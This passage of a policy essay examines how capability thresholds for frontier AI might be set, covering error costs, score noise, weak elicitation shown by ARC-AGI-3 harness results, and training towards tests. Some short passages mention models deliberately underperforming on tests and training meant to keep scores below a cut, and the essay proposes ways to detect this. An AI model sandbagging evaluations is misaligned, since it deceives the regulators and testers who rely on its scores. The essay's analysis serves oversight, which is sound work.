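Other industries have much better data. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Engineers can support such a figure with component tests and records of many flights. An OECD.AI article that shares their paper's title, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against copying these numbers to AI.

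Experts agree more about what thresholds should be like than about how to set them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts generally thought that thresholds should be justified, verifiable by outsiders and explicit about uncertainty, and that companies should not set them alone. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so it may overstate support for them.

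### Errors and what they cost

Every cut score misclassifies some models. If 5 per cent of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will miss 10 dangerous models and flag 95 that are not dangerous.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

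About 30 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous (40 of 135), compared with about 1 per cent of the cleared ones (10 of 865). The test is informative, since a model's chance of being dangerous was 5 per cent before testing. But a regulator who halted every flagged model would be wrong about seven times in ten, and a fifth of the dangerous models would still be cleared. If only 1 per cent of models were dangerous, about 7 per cent of the flagged ones would be.

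Raising the cut wrongly flags fewer models but misses more dangerous ones. The middle cut in the next table is the one used above. The high cut catches half of the dangerous models and flags 2 per cent of the rest, while the low cut catches 96 per cent and flags 40 per cent. The last three columns give a weighted total of the errors, counting each wrongly flagged model as 1 and each missed dangerous model as 3, 10 or 100.

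| Cut | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Cost if a miss counts 3 | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 19 | 94 | 269 | 2,519 |
| Middle | 10 | 95 | 125 | 195 | 1,095 |
| Low | 2 | 380 | 386 | 400 | 580 |

Each of the three cutoffs results in the least total harm from errors under one of these valuations, even though the test and the models are the same. Someone has to decide how bad each error is, because testing can't determine that.

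Doctors have a formula for this. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, derive the probability of disease at which a doctor should intervene:

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + benefit of a true positive)

In their example, a model predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They put the harm of operating needlessly at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, so t = 5 / 85, or about 6 per cent. At that threshold, the model catches 98 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 61 per cent of benign tumours. A threshold of 31 per cent would minimise the number of errors, but it would catch only 88 per cent of cancers. It is right only if both errors are equally bad. The same reasoning can be used to work out the weighting implied by an existing threshold. According to *Quantifying the added value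 of new biomarkers*, starting statins at a 7.5 per cent risk of heart disease implies that missing a case is 12 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

Under the formula, the insight test affects what a regulator should do with the 1,000 models only if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is between about 2.4 and 86 times the harm of halting a safe one. If the ratio is 16, the regulator should halt any model with more than a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous, which means halting the flagged models and releasing the cleared ones. If it is 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the regulator should halt even the cleared models. If it is 2, the limit rises to 33 per cent, and the regulator should release even the flagged models. People who think a catastrophe would be millions of times worse than a delay therefore can't rely on a test like this one to clear a model.

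The right threshold also depends on the action it triggers. Wynants and colleagues observe that a doctor would normally want a higher probability before invasive surgery than before a scan. Similarly, a regulator could order two weeks of extra tests at a score that would not justify a halt. A developer should set the threshold for each action before it sees a new model's score, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that allows the release.

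### Scores near the cut, and room for progress

A model's score varies from one run to the next. Suppose a panel has good reason to think models become dangerous at a true score of 18, and the test's standard error is 1.5 points, about what *The Singularity Gate* reported for its leading model. A model whose true score is 17 would score 18 or more about a quarter of the time. The regulator would need to lower the cut to about 15.5 to have only a 5 per cent chance of clearing a model whose true score is 18.

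Models also improve while people build new safeguards. If scores rise by a point a month and the safeguards take three months, the threshold has to drop by another 3 points, to 12.5. The lower threshold would flag more models that are harmless. This calculation holds only if scores rise steadily, and they may not.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how long testers might take to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that testers detect each level at some rate r. If r is constant, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing once a system is a distance d past the threshold is

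1 − e^(−rd)

With r = 0.5, testers have a 39 per cent chance of noticing that a system has crossed the threshold by the time it is one unit past, and an 86 per cent chance by four units. Better tests raise r and shorten the delay. The single scale is the weakest part of the model, because a system can be very dangerous in software and harmless in biology. Bova and colleagues also assume that testers never detect a danger the system doesn't pose.

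### When one success is enough

An average score is a poor summary of rare insights, because one success can matter even if almost every other attempt fails. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous breakthrough each time it tries. It would score zero on a 100-question test about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), but over 1,000 attempts it would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A company or a criminal group could make that many attempts in an afternoon.

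The 63 per cent figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attempts are independent. A model could also average one success in 1,000 attempts by always solving one problem in 1,000 and never solving the others. In that case, 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen problem would have the same 0.1 per cent chance of success as a single attempt. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since their repeated answers to a question tend to be similar.

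The other assumption is that someone can recognise the successful answer. If a computer can check each idea in five minutes, 1,000 checks take about three and a half days on one machine. If each check needs a week in a laboratory, 1,000 checks done one after another take about 19 years. A low average is therefore less reassuring in cyberattacks and AI research, where checking is often quick, than in biology.

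A system that never succeeds in a test may still be capable of rare successes. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 failures, the rate could be 3 per cent, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. Testers would do better to report the number of verified successes, the number of attempts and the effort needed to check them.

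Bova and colleagues also avoid averages. They estimate a system's danger by the most severe level that any test detects, because testers want to know the worst a system can do. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, so testers can compare two models this way only if both get the same number. One answer marked too generously can also set the maximum.

### What a low score leaves open

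A low score may also mean that the testers didn't elicit the model's best performance. A clear recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. It measures learning and planning, not paradigm-shifting insight. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

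The two scores come from different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The model also used different amounts of reasoning effort for the two headline scores, so the fairest comparison is between scores at the same effort setting.

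| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. A regulator that set the threshold at 80 per cent would flag Astra in the Provider Adapter harness and clear it in the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Much of the apparent leap between the two models was therefore due to the difference in harness.

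OpenAI had found the same problem with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history grew long. Changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

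Each harness suits a different purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms. A regulator worried about harm needs to know what the model can do with the best tools its users will have, so the higher score is the better guide. Commercial incentives may also work against the regulator. OpenAI had a strong incentive to find out why its model scored so low on a prestigious benchmark, but a company has much less reason to investigate a low score that allows it to release a product.

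*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or further training. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With new scaffolding (another name for a harness), the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

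Barnett and Thiergart don't think a safety margin solves the problem. A margin works only if some milder ability appears well before the dangerous one. But the gap between the two might be shorter than the time between tests, or a single improvement might produce both at once. For example, a new training method could make a model better at both having ideas and carrying them out, so a model that scored 9 in spring could be dangerous by summer without ever having scored 13.

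Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but evaluators have at least two available. The stronger one is that a regulator only needs to know what a particular kind of attacker could get out of a model, not everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle show this for existing models, provided the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. This reply is strongest when the attackers are amateurs. It is weak when they are governments or when anyone can download the model, because the attackers can then do everything the testers did.

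The other reply is that failures still count as evidence. In the example of 1,000 models, a cleared model's chance of being dangerous fell from 5 to about 1 per cent, which is useful but not proof. But that drop depends on the test catching 80 per cent of dangerous models. If weak elicitation reduced that rate to 20 per cent, more than 4 per cent of the cleared models would be dangerous, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety.

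Two further problems remain no matter how well the test is run. The model may deliberately underperform. The score also measures only what the model can do with the tools available on the day of the test, and users will keep finding better tools for as long as they have access to the model.

### Why equal gains may not be equal

The laboratory's score doubled from 9 to 18, but its model may not have become twice as insightful. Most benchmarks count how many tasks a model completes, so the size of a gain depends on which tasks the makers chose. Suppose 60 of the 100 problems on a test can be solved with one technique. A model that learns the technique gains 60 points from a single improvement. A later model might make a much deeper advance and gain only 5. The test could still rank the models correctly, but nobody could use its scores to tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down, or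 extrapolate from them to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

Equal gains in success rate can also have very different consequences. A rise from 50 to 51.9 per cent hardly matters for most purposes, but a rise from 98 to 99.9 per cent, also 1.9 points, cuts the number of failures by a factor of 20. The second gain matters most in a plan with many steps that must all succeed.

Danger may rise suddenly at a certain level of insight. An attacker who lacks one idea gains nothing from a model until it can supply that idea, and gains little from any insight beyond that. Nearly all of the increase in danger might therefore come between two adjacent scores, such as 18 and 19.

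A scale with a physical meaning would help, such as the number of attempts or the amount of money a model needs for each verified breakthrough. If the figure fell from 1,000 attempts to 500, breakthroughs would have become twice as easy to get, whereas a rise from 9 to 18 points doesn't show how much easier they have become. The regulator would still have to find out how many of those breakthroughs could do harm.

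### Training towards the test

The incentive to coach a model for a test, or to hide its insight, is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. Schuett and colleagues included the law among the challenges of thresholds they put to their experts.

Suppose a developer trains its model on hundreds of puzzles in the style of an insight test, and the model's score on the test rises from 9 to 18. On new puzzles by different authors, its score rises only from 9 to 10. About eight of the nine points gained on the test reflect familiarity with it. This can also happen without the developer intending it, because puzzles from a popular test spread across the internet and end up in training data.

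If a score of 18 triggered restrictions, a developer could train a model to give cautious, conventional answers to anything that looked like an insight test, lowering its score from 19 to 17. Such training is hard to detect from the answers alone, but testers could check for it by briefly retraining a copy of the model to do its best on similar problems. If the copy scored much higher, the original score understated the model's ability. A regulator could also compare scores across many models. If many scored 17 and almost none scored 18, some developers were probably aiming to stay below the threshold.

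Secret questions that change with every round are the best protection against both kinds of training. Testers would also need to run the old models on each new set to keep the scores comparable.

### The requirements in one place

The table assumes that the test already measures insight. No existing insight test meets all of the requirements, and most were never meant to.

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Result that would refute the use | Met by an existing insight test? |
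|---|---|---|---|
| A stated harm | A risk model linking insight to a named harm and actor | High scorers do no better on safe stand-ins for the harm than equally capable low scorers | No |
| A reason for the cut | Documented judgements by a qualified panel, with the cost of each error | A second panel puts the cut somewhere very different | No |
| Known error rates | Scores for models whose danger other tests have established | Flagged models prove no more dangerous than cleared ones | No |
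| Stable results near the cut | Repeated runs with several judges | The same model often lands on different sides | Partly: *The Singularity Gate* gives standard errors, but changing the judges changes its rankings |
| Strong elicitation | Many attempts with the best available tools | A better harness moves a cleared model past the cut | Partly: ARIA allowed up to 24 hours and counted the best of three attempts |
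| Room for progress | A record of scores and dangerous abilities over several generations of models | A dangerous ability appears before the score reaches the cut | No |
| Resistance to training | Fresh, secret questions in every round | Scores rise on familiar questions but not on new ones | Partly: some tests use only findings newer than the model |
| A suitable action | A trial showing that the score improves decisions | Decisions are no better than they were without it | No |

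The requirement in the third row will be the hardest to meet, because estimating error rates takes a fair number of models known to be dangerous, and there will hopefully be few of them.

### A prompt for closer testing

An insight score could still be useful for a lower-stakes decision, such as whether to inspect a model more closely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a threshold indicates when a model's potential risks "warrant deeper inspection" and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. The Forum also says that a biosafety threshold for models that help novices should mainly inform decisions about further risk assessment or further safeguards.

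Errors matter much less when a flag leads only to more tests. Suppose specialists examine the 135 flagged models with a second test that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If the second test doesn't repeat the first one's errors, it would flag 36 of the 40 dangerous models and about 5 of the 95 harmless ones, so about 88 per cent of the models flagged by both tests would be dangerous. The specialists would examine 135 models instead of 1,000, but they would not examine the 10 dangerous models that the insight test cleared.

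For that reason, a low score should not excuse a model from any test that it would otherwise face. Zieky and Perie's question about how people make the decision now matters here, because leading developers already run specialist tests on their most capable models. If a model will be tested for cyberattacks and biological weapons anyway, a high insight score can only change how the testers spend their time. They might make more attempts, hire experts in the fields where the model had its best ideas, or look for threats that the standard tests don't cover.

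If a model scores high, its developer can also no longer argue that the model is safe because it scores low. Transformer reports that several researchers expected this argument to fail as models improved. The developer then needs another reason to call the model safe. One option is a control evaluation, in which testers assume that the model is trying to get around its safeguards and check whether it can.

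The laboratory whose model scored 18 could therefore respond without a halt. It could ask specialists whether any of the model's best answers would help someone cause harm, and run a few thousand more attempts on harmless problems that resemble dangerous ones. The laboratory would learn more about the danger from a few weeks of this work than from another nine points on the test.
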